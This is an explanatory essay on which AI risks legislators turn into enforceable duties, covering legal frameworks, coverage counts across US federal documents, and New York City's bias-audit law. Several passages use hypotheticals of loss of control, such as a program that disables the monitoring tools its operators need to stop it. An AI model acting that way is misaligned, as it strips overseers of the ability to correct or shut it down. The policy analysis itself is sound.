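# Which AI Risks Legislators Turn into Concrete Duties and Which Stay Aspirations

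## What separates a concrete duty from an aspiration in an AI law?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) name many harms, from discrimination in hiring to AI systems that escape their operators' control, but legislators turn only some of them into concrete duties. A concrete duty is a binding requirement that specifies who must do what, by when or above what threshold, so that someone can prove a breach and the breach has a consequence. Aspirational language names a risk or a goal without setting a requirement that anyone could be shown to have broken.

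A common claim is that AI laws impose duties to address familiar harms but only mention loss of control. Testing it requires looking beyond titles and preambles to the passages that oblige somebody. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that American federal and state legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the last few years. They built software that scores how strongly a bill emphasizes goals such as safety or civil rights, and they deliberately don't assess the bill's effects. A high score doesn't mean that a bill imposes duties, because a bill could mention safety on every page and still oblige nobody.

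Five of the risks that legislators name make a good comparison, because they run from the long familiar to the new:

- Bias: a résumé-screening program ranks women below equally qualified men.
- Privacy: an app maker sells transcripts of its users' conversations with a chatbot.
- Unreliability: a hospital's dosing software recommends ten times the right amount of a drug.
- Loss of human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own choices free of manipulation or undue dependence: a companion chatbot sends guilt-inducing messages whenever a lonely teenager tries to log off. (Engineers also use "autonomy" for a machine that acts on its own, which is a different thing.)
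- Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system: a program that runs a company's servers disables the monitoring tools its operators would need to stop it.

### Which texts bind whom

A bill binds nobody until a legislature enacts it as a statute, which can then bind companies, individuals or government bodies, depending on its wording. Legislators often leave the details to an agency, whose regulations also have the force of law. Chemical safety rules followed this sequence after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to make the Labor Department finalize rules on hazardous chemicals, which the department's safety agency adopted in 1992. A company that ignored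 the 1992 regulation broke the law, even though Congress had not written its details.

Guidance is weaker than regulation. Food regulators publish guides on how to write a food-safety plan, and a meat processor may disregard the guide but not the regulation behind it. An agency memorandum applies inside government. When the White House budget office tells agencies how to buy and use AI, the agencies must comply, but a software vendor is affected only through the terms of its contracts. Courts would enforce very little of a voluntary code against its signatories unless a statute or contract gives it some legal effect.

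Executive orders cause the most confusion because news reports often present them as laws for the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* cites a 1957 House committee description of such orders as generally governing officials and agencies, and usually affecting private individuals only indirectly. The Service also explains that a valid order has the force of law, but that the president's power to issue it must come from the Constitution or from Congress. So if an order directs the Commerce Department to develop tests for AI models, the department has a duty but the developers do not, unless the order also uses a power over companies that Congress has already granted. A later president can also revoke an order, as President Trump did in January 2025 with the broad AI order that President Biden had signed in October 2023.

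### Five questions for any provision

The type of text determines only whether it could bind a company. Whether a particular provision does so in a way that matters depends on who must act, what they must do, what number, date or threshold applies, what evidence shows compliance, and what happens after a breach.

Two provisions illustrate the difference. The first is invented but of a common type: "It is the sense of Congress that developers should build AI safely and keep it under human control." The second, from California's 2025 statute SB 53, gives developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, a term the statute defines.

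| Question | "Sense of Congress" clause | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody; developers appear only as the subject of an opinion | The developer of the frontier model |
| What must they do? | Nothing definite; "safely" has no fixed content | Report the incident to a state office |
| What number, date or threshold applies? | None | 15 days from discovery |
| What evidence shows compliance? | None, since no conduct would count as failure | The date of the report, set against internal logs and messages |
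| What follows a breach? | Nothing | The state attorney general can sue a large developer for a civil penalty |

Enacting the clause as part of a statute would not change the left-hand column. According to the Congressional Research Service, a "sense of" provision in an enacted law still only expresses the opinion of Congress or of one chamber. A purpose clause ("the purpose of this Act is to promote safe AI") does slightly more, because a judge may consult it when an operative section is ambiguous, but it imposes no duty by itself.

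The deadline still depends on judgment, because someone has to decide whether an event meets the definition of an incident. It runs only from discovery, so it may never begin for a developer with poor monitoring. The deadline also does nothing directly to prevent the incident, and a developer that reports a disaster on day 14 has complied.

### Obligation, precision, delegation

The five questions have a precedent in the study of international agreements, where scholars have long had to explain why some treaties work like domestic law and others are little more than public statements. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides legalization into three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the actors. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what they must or must not do. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies,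 have authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. The paper's model case of a highly legalized rule is a congressional cap on emissions of a pollutant, which is binding, sets a numerical limit, and is interpreted and applied by regulators and courts.

The questions about who must act and what they must do test for obligation, as does the wording of the verb. Abbott and colleagues cite the International Monetary Fund's articles, which are formally binding but create a weak obligation at best where they require member states only to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies. The question about numbers and dates tests for precision, and the one about breach tests for delegation, since somebody has to impose the penalty. Evidence has no exact counterpart among the three, but it belongs in the test because a regulator who cannot see whether a company complied can do little to enforce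 even a clear rule.

Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary without the others. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. Agenda 21, the environmental program that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, is highly elaborate but was never meant to be binding. A voluntary AI code with forty pages of technical commitments would be similar, which is one reason length and technical detail are a poor guide to whether a company has a duty.

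The five questions measure whether anyone can show a breach, not whether a rule is strict or improves safety. A statute that required every developer to post one paragraph about safety each January, or be fined, would pass all five and might achieve nothing. Abbott and colleagues likewise leave both the content of a rule and actual compliance with it out of their definition. They also give a case where the vaguer instruction works better. Drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour, and who take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual, will slow down more for that sign than for a 55 limit.

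### Rules and standards

The older legal distinction between rules and standards bears on the question about numbers. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, and "do not drive recklessly" is a standard. Lawmakers decide in advance which conduct a rule forbids, while a court usually decides afterwards, on the facts of the case, whether someone's conduct violated a standard.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules and standards by their costs. Rules typically cost more to create because someone has to work out their content beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for people trying to predict how the law will apply to their plans and for judges who later assess what they did. When people can cheaply find out how a rule applies to them, their conduct is more likely to follow it.

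A company can check before release whether its medical software meets a legal limit of a 2 percent error rate on a fixed test, but if the law requires the software to be "reasonably reliable," the company needs a lawyer and still has to guess whether it complies. Before lawmakers can set the numerical limit, however, someone must establish that 2 percent is the right figure and that the test measures the right thing, which may not be possible for a new kind of system.

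Kaplow also separates when a law's content is set from how complex the law is. A rule can be a single number or a hundred pages, and a standard can list a dozen factors for the judge to weigh. A standard is therefore not the same as an aspiration, because a court that enforces "use reasonable care" does set a threshold, though only after the conduct.

### Duties to follow a process and duties to reach a result

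Concrete duties come in two broad forms. An outcome duty obliges someone to reach or avoid a stated result, such as an error rate below a limit. A procedural duty obliges them to carry out a process, such as writing a plan, testing or reporting, whatever the result. The deadline in the table above is procedural.

Coglianese and Lazer give the fullest account of why a government would settle for regulating process. They write that regulators can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when it produces its output. Technology-based rules prescribe the equipment or the steps, and performance-based rules set the result. The best-known form of procedural duty, which they call management-based regulation, applies at the planning stage. It requires the firm to analyze its own hazards and write its own internal rules, under criteria the government sets.

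Meat inspection is an example. For decades, US inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is ill-suited to finding microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant must list the hazards at each stage of processing and identify the points where it can control them. For each point it sets a limit, decides how often to check, and writes down what it will do when a reading falls outside the limit. It must also keep extensive records, which inspectors may read. The plan needs no advance approval, but the department can later find the plant in violation if the plan doesn't meet the requirements or if the plant ships contaminated food.

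That last condition ties the paperwork to a result. Without it, a plant could write an excellent plan, follow it, poison people and still comply, at least with this regulation.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the approach can be effective where firms differ greatly from one another and regulators have trouble monitoring outputs. The second condition fits frontier AI well, since nobody can yet directly measure a model's risk of catastrophe. The drawback they identify is that "good management" is ambiguous, so officials have to get involved in the firm's work at several stages. A frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, is the same kind of plan as the meat plant's and has the same weakness if no official examines it.

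Procedural duties can be entirely concrete, while a duty worded as an outcome, such as "Developers shall keep their systems safe," can be empty and fail most of the five questions.

### When abstract wording still binds

A serious objection is that vague law can be strong law. The US Sherman Act forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade" without much elaboration, yet antitrust lawyers treat it as binding. Abbott and colleagues rank regimes of this kind as virtually equal to fully legalized ones, because courts and agencies have turned the phrase into an increasingly precise body of precedent. European competition law developed in the same way.

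Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that abstraction in an AI treaty "does not necessarily imply less robust obligations." The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the European Union (EU). Countries that join must adopt or maintain measures on dignity and individual autonomy, transparency, non-discrimination, privacy, reliability and several other principles. The treaty is abstract in that it contains no numbers and, unlike the EU's AI Act of 2024, does not sort systems by level of risk.

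The argument rests partly on weak points in the AI Act. A system for examining asylum claims falls in one of the Act's high-risk areas, but it isn't labelled high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". (A system that profiles people always keeps the label.) Precise categories leave room for such exemptions, and the AI convention has no such categories. The argument also relies on courts. The European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so judges could in time give the AI convention's principles more specific meaning.

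Stoyanova's own reading of the drafts, however, suggests that the duties are weak. The first draft, from June 2022, provided for bans on systems with unacceptable risks, but the final text requires governments only to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban". Negotiators also replaced the national supervisory authorities in that draft with looser "mechanisms" for oversight. Governments must take measures to promote reliability, but not to ensure it. The duties also fall on states, so the convention reaches a company only through what its government decides to do.

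The convention also does not yet have the backing that made the Sherman Act strong. When Stoyanova wrote, the human rights court had not ruled on any harm from an AI system. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, whose latest entry dates from June 2026, lists 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified. The EU also declared that it will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, so a European developer will find its actual duties in that more detailed text.

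Abstract wording binds strongly when an injured person or an official can bring a case, when courts have decided enough cases for lawyers to predict the next one, or when a regulator with staff and powers specifies what the wording requires. Where none of these exists, Abbott and colleagues observe, the people a vague norm is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves.

Courts also need cases to define what a broad duty requires. Rejected applicants regularly sue under broad bans on discrimination, and the rulings establish what those bans cover. A broad duty to keep AI systems under human control might not be tested in court until after a serious failure, unless a regulator had already specified what it requires.

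## How have researchers counted which risks get detailed treatment, and what did they find?

Asking five questions about a single clause takes a few minutes, or much longer if the clause depends on definitions and exemptions, so researchers surveying hundreds of laws and bills use a coarser method. They record whether each document mentions a risk and whether it describes specific measures against it. A risk's breadth is the share of documents that mention it, and its depth is the share of those documents that also describe specific measures. A bill with one sentence about privacy counts only toward privacy's breadth, while a bill with a page on how companies must store personal data counts toward both.

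### AGORA and its human annotators

Much of this work draws on the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University opened in July 2024 with researchers from Purdue University. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes its contents as laws, regulations, standards and similar instruments that "directly and substantively" address AI. Screeners leave out bills that mention AI only in passing or in their findings. They also break up large packages such as the annual US defense authorization act, which is mostly unrelated to AI, and enter the AI provisions separately. A "document" in AGORA can therefore be a long bill or one section of a defense act.

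Annotators decide which of 77 codes apply to each document, based only on its operative text. The codes cover risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives and fields of use. A second annotator then reviews the whole document and settles disagreements with the first. Two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents to test the process. Their agreement was 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly. Agreement on individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1, so trained annotators using the same codebook still disagreed fairly often about some concepts.

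The Emerging Technology Observatory, the part of CSET that runs the archive, used these human codes to describe enacted law. Its *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them from defense authorization acts. Most of the 147 commission studies, call for assessments, support research and training, bring stakeholders together or order someone to write further governance documents. Very few set performance requirements for AI systems. Security is the most common risk-related concept, followed by reliability and safety.

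One of these provisions, from the defense act for fiscal year 2025, gives the director of the National Security Agency 90 days to establish an Artificial Intelligence Security Center. It specifies an actor, an action and a date, so it does well on the first three of the five questions. It imposes no duties on companies that build AI.

### A language model as coder

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, needed finer risk categories than AGORA's own. Its taxonomy has 24 risks in seven domains, from unfair discrimination to "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". A large language model reads each AGORA document and gives it one of three scores on each risk:

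- 1, no coverage: the document does not mention the risk.
- 2, minimal coverage: the document mentions the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences, and describes no specific measures against it.
- 3, good coverage: the document describes measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

A document counts as covering a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. For instance, a passage that sets up an oversight board does not count as coverage of "governance failure" unless it explains how oversight might fail.

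To choose the model, the MIT group and CSET compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They picked Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, and used it to classify more than 950 documents, a number that has since passed 1,000. Six documents are a small sample for testing classifications that cover 24 risks and three possible scores. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way and that it relies on spot-checks to find misclassifications in the meantime.

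The model tends to overstate coverage when a text contains general language about governance, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative advises readers to treat the scores as broad patterns. According to the group's *AI Governance Map*, the model also interpreted "governance failure," one of the 24 categories, too poorly for anyone to conclude that it is among the most covered risks.

A separate project gives some idea of how well a model can do this kind of work. *Unmitigated?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify passages in documents from the world's largest companies by the same 24 risks. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model agreed with human reviewers at 0.64 to 0.88, depending on the reviewer, while the reviewers agreed with each other at only 0.43 to 0.72.

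Those figures are encouraging for the method, but they cover only the easiest decision, whether a passage acknowledges any AI risk. They do not show whether the model chose the right risk or could tell a detailed measure from a passing mention, and judging depth requires both. They also come from a different model reading a different kind of text. The human figures suggest that exact counts are unlikely from any coder, human or machine.

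### Depth and breadth in 684 federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful count for comparing the five risks. It uses the MIT scores for the 684 US federal documents in AGORA whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The paper mainly compares the documents' coverage of each risk with 272 experts' judgments of how vulnerable different sectors of the economy are to it, but it also reports how many documents received each score for every risk.

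The table gives their counts for the six categories closest to the five risks. Loss of control has two rows because no single category matches it. The percentages of all documents are the counts divided by 684.

| Risk category | Documents that mention it | Breadth (share of all 684) | Documents with detailed measures | Depth (share of mentions) | Detailed documents as a share of all 684 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
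| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% | 5.4% |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% | 7.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% | 10.4% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% | 1.5% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% | 5.8% |

Familiar harms do not consistently get more detailed treatment than loss of control. Depth is high for discrimination but not for privacy or robustness, and it is not low for the last two rows. Privacy has a depth of 26.1%, although privacy law is decades old, and AI pursuing its own goals has a depth of 26.3%. A federal document that mentions misaligned goals is therefore about as likely to describe specific measures as one that mentions privacy.

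Privacy appears in 184 documents and misaligned goals in 38. About a quarter of the documents that mention each risk include detailed measures on it, which comes to 48 for privacy and 10 for misaligned goals. This evidence suggests that loss of control gets less detailed treatment mainly because federal texts so rarely raise it.

The depth figure for misaligned goals is less reliable, though, because it rests on only 38 documents. If the language model misjudged four of them in the same direction, the true depth could be as low as 16% or as high as 37%. Four such errors among the 184 privacy documents would move that figure only to 24% or 28%. Hung and colleagues advise caution with depth scores for rarely mentioned risks and mark every category with 34 or fewer mentions, a cutoff that misaligned goals narrowly exceeds.

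Still, risks that federal documents mention equally often differ a good deal in how much detail they get. Exposure to toxic content, misaligned goals and environmental harm each appear in 38 documents. Seventeen of the documents that mention toxic content have detailed measures on it, compared with ten for misaligned goals and only two for environmental harm. Legislators already know toxic content well from arguments about social media.

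Other parts of the count also fail to line up with how familiar a harm is. The category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm has a depth of 42.9%, slightly above discrimination. More documents have detailed measures on dangerous capabilities than on unfair discrimination, 40 against 37. (A second bias category, unequal performance across groups, has 32 detailed documents out of 84 mentions. Some documents probably appear in both bias categories, so adding the two would overstate the total.)

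Robustness, the taxonomy's nearest equivalent to unreliability, has more documents that treat it in detail than any other risk in the table. Another 190 documents mention it in no more than a few sentences. Such brief mentions are normal for the archive, where none of the 24 risks has a depth above 50%. The most widely mentioned risk, attacks on the security of AI systems, comes up in 332 documents, but only 73 treat it in detail.

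The table cannot show how many of these documents deal with loss of control as such. The category "AI pursuing its own goals" is too narrow, because people can lose control of a system for other reasons, such as a monitoring failure. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" is too broad, because it covers weapons development, hacking, deception and self-replication, whether the cause is a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction. A bill about criminals using AI to design a pathogen would count here even if it did not address whether anyone could shut the model down. The human agency category complicates the count further, because its definition covers both AI decisions that reduce human control and people who hand over their own choices.

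### Why one matrix puts alignment first

A 2026 matrix by a single analyst seems to contradict the federal count. The analyst scored how 21 governance instruments treat each of 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 meant the instrument did not mention the risk, and 1 meant it mentioned the risk only in a preamble or in general principles. A score of 2 meant it set out specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices, and 3 meant it backed them with audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body.

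The average score over all 609 combinations was 0.64 out of 3. The analyst also grouped the risks into eight categories, which gives 168 combinations, and reported that 58% of these scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. That 2% is only three or four combinations, nearly all from two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. A score of 3 is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a concrete duty, because it requires somebody to enforce the provision. A score of 2 may mean only that an official body recommended something.

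"Alignment and control" had the highest average, at 1.04. Alignment means building AI systems whose goals match what people want. Risks to governance and institutions averaged 0.85, risks to people and society 0.35, and economic risks 0.30. In the federal count, by contrast, misaligned goals were among the least mentioned risks.

Most of the conflict comes from the choice of texts. The analyst picked instruments for their prominence, geographic spread and relevance to frontier AI, including the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at a 2023 summit on AI safety. The federal corpus includes nearly everything that federal authorities write about AI. One entry is a section on research fellowships for hydrologists, which names AI as a possible research priority and has little reason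 to discuss loss of control. Hung and colleagues count that section the same way they would count a major executive order.

The matrix also includes AI companies' safety policies, which are unusually detailed on alignment and control. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies each scored 2.3 on that topic, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3. The company policies are voluntary, so their high scores reveal little about what the law requires.

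Company policies explain only part of the result, however. Without those two, the average for alignment and control falls from 1.04 to about 0.91, and the average for governance, where they scored 1.3 and 1.0, falls from 0.85 to about 0.82. This cuts the lead of alignment and control over governance by about half. Much of the remaining lead probably comes from the choice of instruments with frontier AI in mind and from a category broad enough that general safety testing counts toward it.

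One person also assigned the scores, without a second coder. The leading figure of 1.04 is low, since a score of 1 means that an instrument mentions a risk without doing anything about it.

### Provisions and their legal force in twenty jurisdictions

Neither the federal count nor the matrix sorts every measure by whether it is binding. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, did so by counting single provisions and recording the legal form of each. Their sample is the European Union and nineteen others, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, none of which currently hosts a developer of frontier models. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas:

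- assessment of risks to a whole sector or society;
- evaluation of models, and checks on what companies claim about them;
- prohibitions, together with the means of detecting breaches;
- reporting of serious incidents.

The researchers worked from the official texts and checked the results for each jurisdiction with an outside expert before ending the search there. If a completed search found nothing in one of the four areas, they recorded that absence as a finding, so readers can tell a country that has no incident-reporting rule from one that nobody checked.

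Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, codes of practice, national strategies and proposals, and they fail the five-question test because they don't legally oblige anyone to act. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public bodies set up to evaluate models have the power to act on their findings.

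Their results on prohibitions bear directly on loss of control. They distinguish bans on uses, which forbid something a person might do with a system, from bans on capabilities, which forbid any system able to do a certain thing, regardless of who uses it, and bans on harmful results, which apply whatever the design or intent. Bans on uses outnumber bans on capabilities by nearly four to one.

A law against making sexual images of a real person without consent bans a use, and the police enforce it against whoever made the images. A ban on a capability would apply to the developer and, as Schwab and colleagues point out, would imply testing before release. Bans on uses are poorly suited to loss of control, because there may be no one misusing the system. If, during an ordinary task, a program disables the tools that monitor it, its operators have not broken the ban.

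The study's scope probably doesn't explain why it found so few bans on capabilities. Schwab and colleagues included any provision that addressed loss of control or AI that helps people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even if the provision was in a law about AI in general. They looked for these provisions before applying their ordinary test because that test tended to exclude them.

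The mapping also leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, so its results describe what other governments have written for models that mostly come from abroad. It also excludes court decisions, voluntary company commitments and everything to do with defense. It is a working paper, and language models helped extract much of the data.

### Dead bills, older laws and missing states

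Counts based on AGORA mix enacted laws with proposed ones. In the full MIT mapping, most documents fall under "hard law", meaning legal obligations that a court or an agency could enforce. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that 43% of these documents are enacted, 46% are defunct, and the rest are proposals. A bill that died in committee can still count as hard law because it would have been binding if it had passed.

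AGORA is also meant to include every federal AI bill proposed since 2020, so a bill reintroduced in each new Congress can be counted several times. Hung and colleagues accurately describe what they measure as documentary attention. The ten documents they found with detailed measures on misaligned goals could be statutes, executive orders or dead bills, in any proportion.

AGORA also omits older laws, which affects the five risks unequally. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains that AGORA excludes laws of general application, such as securities regulation, civil rights law and the common law of torts (the rules under which injured people sue for damages). It therefore omits the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include federal guidance that applied the act to AI. An employer whose résumé filter ranks women below equally qualified men can break that act without breaking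 any AI law.

Older laws also cover privacy and product safety, but a count of AI documents misses them. No comparably large body of law covers AI systems that escape their operators' control, although people injured in such an event might be able to sue under tort law. The difference in concrete duties between bias and loss of control is therefore probably larger than the federal table shows.

The 684 documents are all federal, so they do not include California's SB 53. AGORA collects state documents only as its staff come across them, and Hung and colleagues do not attempt to cover states. A count that included state laws on frontier models would probably find more detailed measures on loss of control, though still in only a few texts.

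### Why a high score is not a duty

The language model tends to count general governance language as coverage, which makes some of the federal totals hard to believe. It found "competitive dynamics" in 251 of the 684 documents. The taxonomy defines that risk as a race in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems, but federal texts often mention competition with China as a reason to build AI faster. Counting those passages would produce a large total with little detail behind it. Consistent with this, only 41 of the 251 documents got the top score. If the same thing happened with privacy or robustness, the table overstates their breadth and understates their depth.

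The scoring guide leaves out most of the five questions, so even a perfect coder would give the top score to voluntary guidance with a page of testing procedures. A one-sentence ban backed by a fine might get only the middle score, because good coverage typically takes a paragraph under the guide.

Much of the detail also concerns the government itself. In the federal study, public administration has a depth of 68.6% and national security 68.0%. No other sector reaches 45%, and finance and health care are below 40%. A document can describe in detail how an agency should test the software it buys without requiring anything of a bank, a hospital, or the company that trained the model.

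Hung and colleagues think short treatment may be a sign of symbolic governance, in which officials acknowledge a risk but never turn it into enforceable terms. They also allow that some drafters wrote briefly to keep the rules flexible, and they conclude that length and specificity alone cannot show which explanation is right.

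## How specific are the duties on bias, and do they hold?

Of the five risks, bias had the greatest depth in the federal count, probably in part because lawmakers already had a way to measure it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate, and American courts have long applied it to practices that look neutral but screen out one group more than another, which lawyers call disparate impact. In 1978 federal agencies adopted guidelines with a simple calculation for detecting it.

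Suppose a résumé-screening program advances 80 of 200 men and 42 of 150 women to an interview. The selection rates are 40% for men and 28% for women, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70. By custom, a ratio below 0.80 (four-fifths) suggests disparate impact. Advancing six more women would have raised the ratio to 0.80.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that the four-fifths mark is only a rule of thumb. A low ratio gives officials a reason to investigate, and the employer can still defend the practice by showing that it measures something the job requires. The ratio can also change sharply with a single decision when groups are small. If the program advances 8 of 20 men and 4 of 15 women, the ratio is 0.67, and advancing one more of those women would raise it to 0.83.

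Its advantage is that anyone who knows the applicants' sex and race, and which of them advanced, can calculate it without examining the software or understanding why it ranks people as it does.

### What New York City requires of employers

New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms, is based on this ratio. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers and employment agencies may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

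Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an auditor is not independent if they helped develop or use the tool, or if they have a job with, or a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, because a tool with acceptable ratios for women and for Black applicants can still have a low ratio for Black women. The employer must keep the summary online for at least six months after last using the tool.

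When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This comparison can miss a large disparity. A tool might place half the men and half the women above the median, for a ratio of 1.00, and still give nearly all of the top tenth of scores to men. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would then interview hardly any women.

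The notice requirement is weaker than it sounds. An employer can meet it with one general notice on its careers page that mentions no particular job. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to provide one.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They also point out that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting.

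### A duty to publish, with no passing score

None of these requirements depends on the size of the ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says the law "does not require any specific actions" when an audit seems to show disparate impact. Local Law 144 lets the employer in the example above publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the program. The department's rule illustrates the calculation with a fictional "culture fit" test on which white applicants have a ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33, and it attaches no consequence to either figure.

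This is still a concrete duty under the five questions. The law makes the employer responsible, sets deadlines, treats the posted summary as the evidence, and imposes a daily fine for violations. The duty is procedural, however, and the matching outcome duty is in general discrimination law. The department refers complaints about actual discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Splitting the two duties this way gives some employers a reason not to comply. An employer that publishes a low ratio satisfies Local Law 144 but also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise some clients that breaking the city's law is less risky than complying.

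### What people found when they looked for the audits

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

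These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20% is normally outside the law, while a competitor that gives the same score 50% and the interview 30% is inside it. Outsiders cannot see these weights or tell whether a missing audit reflects a violation, a lawful exemption or no tool at all, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

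Of the 26 employers that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

The study has limits. Its sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students never applied for a job, so they could not see notices that employers email to applicants. Even so, the study exposes a gap in a law that seems to do well on all five questions, because outsiders can see evidence of compliance but would need evidence from inside the company to show a breach.

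The published audits look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. In interviews for a companion study, however, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down its report, which had ratios below 0.80 for two groups, before the students began their search. These findings are consistent with selective publication, but the data cannot prove it. The reports also omitted a fifth of the impact ratios under a provision that lets auditors skip any group making up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

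Enforcement was poor too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarizes a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement system from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 line about hiring tools never reached it. The department also checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

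Employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them cannot explain the difference between one and 17, because both offices reviewed the same material. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement across the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Law firms have a commercial reason to predict stricter enforcement, but extra funding and staff make the forecast plausible.

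### Colorado's standard of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but it set no impact ratio. The act covered decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and other important services. A company that ran a risk-management program and assessed the impact of its systems every year, among other steps, would have gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

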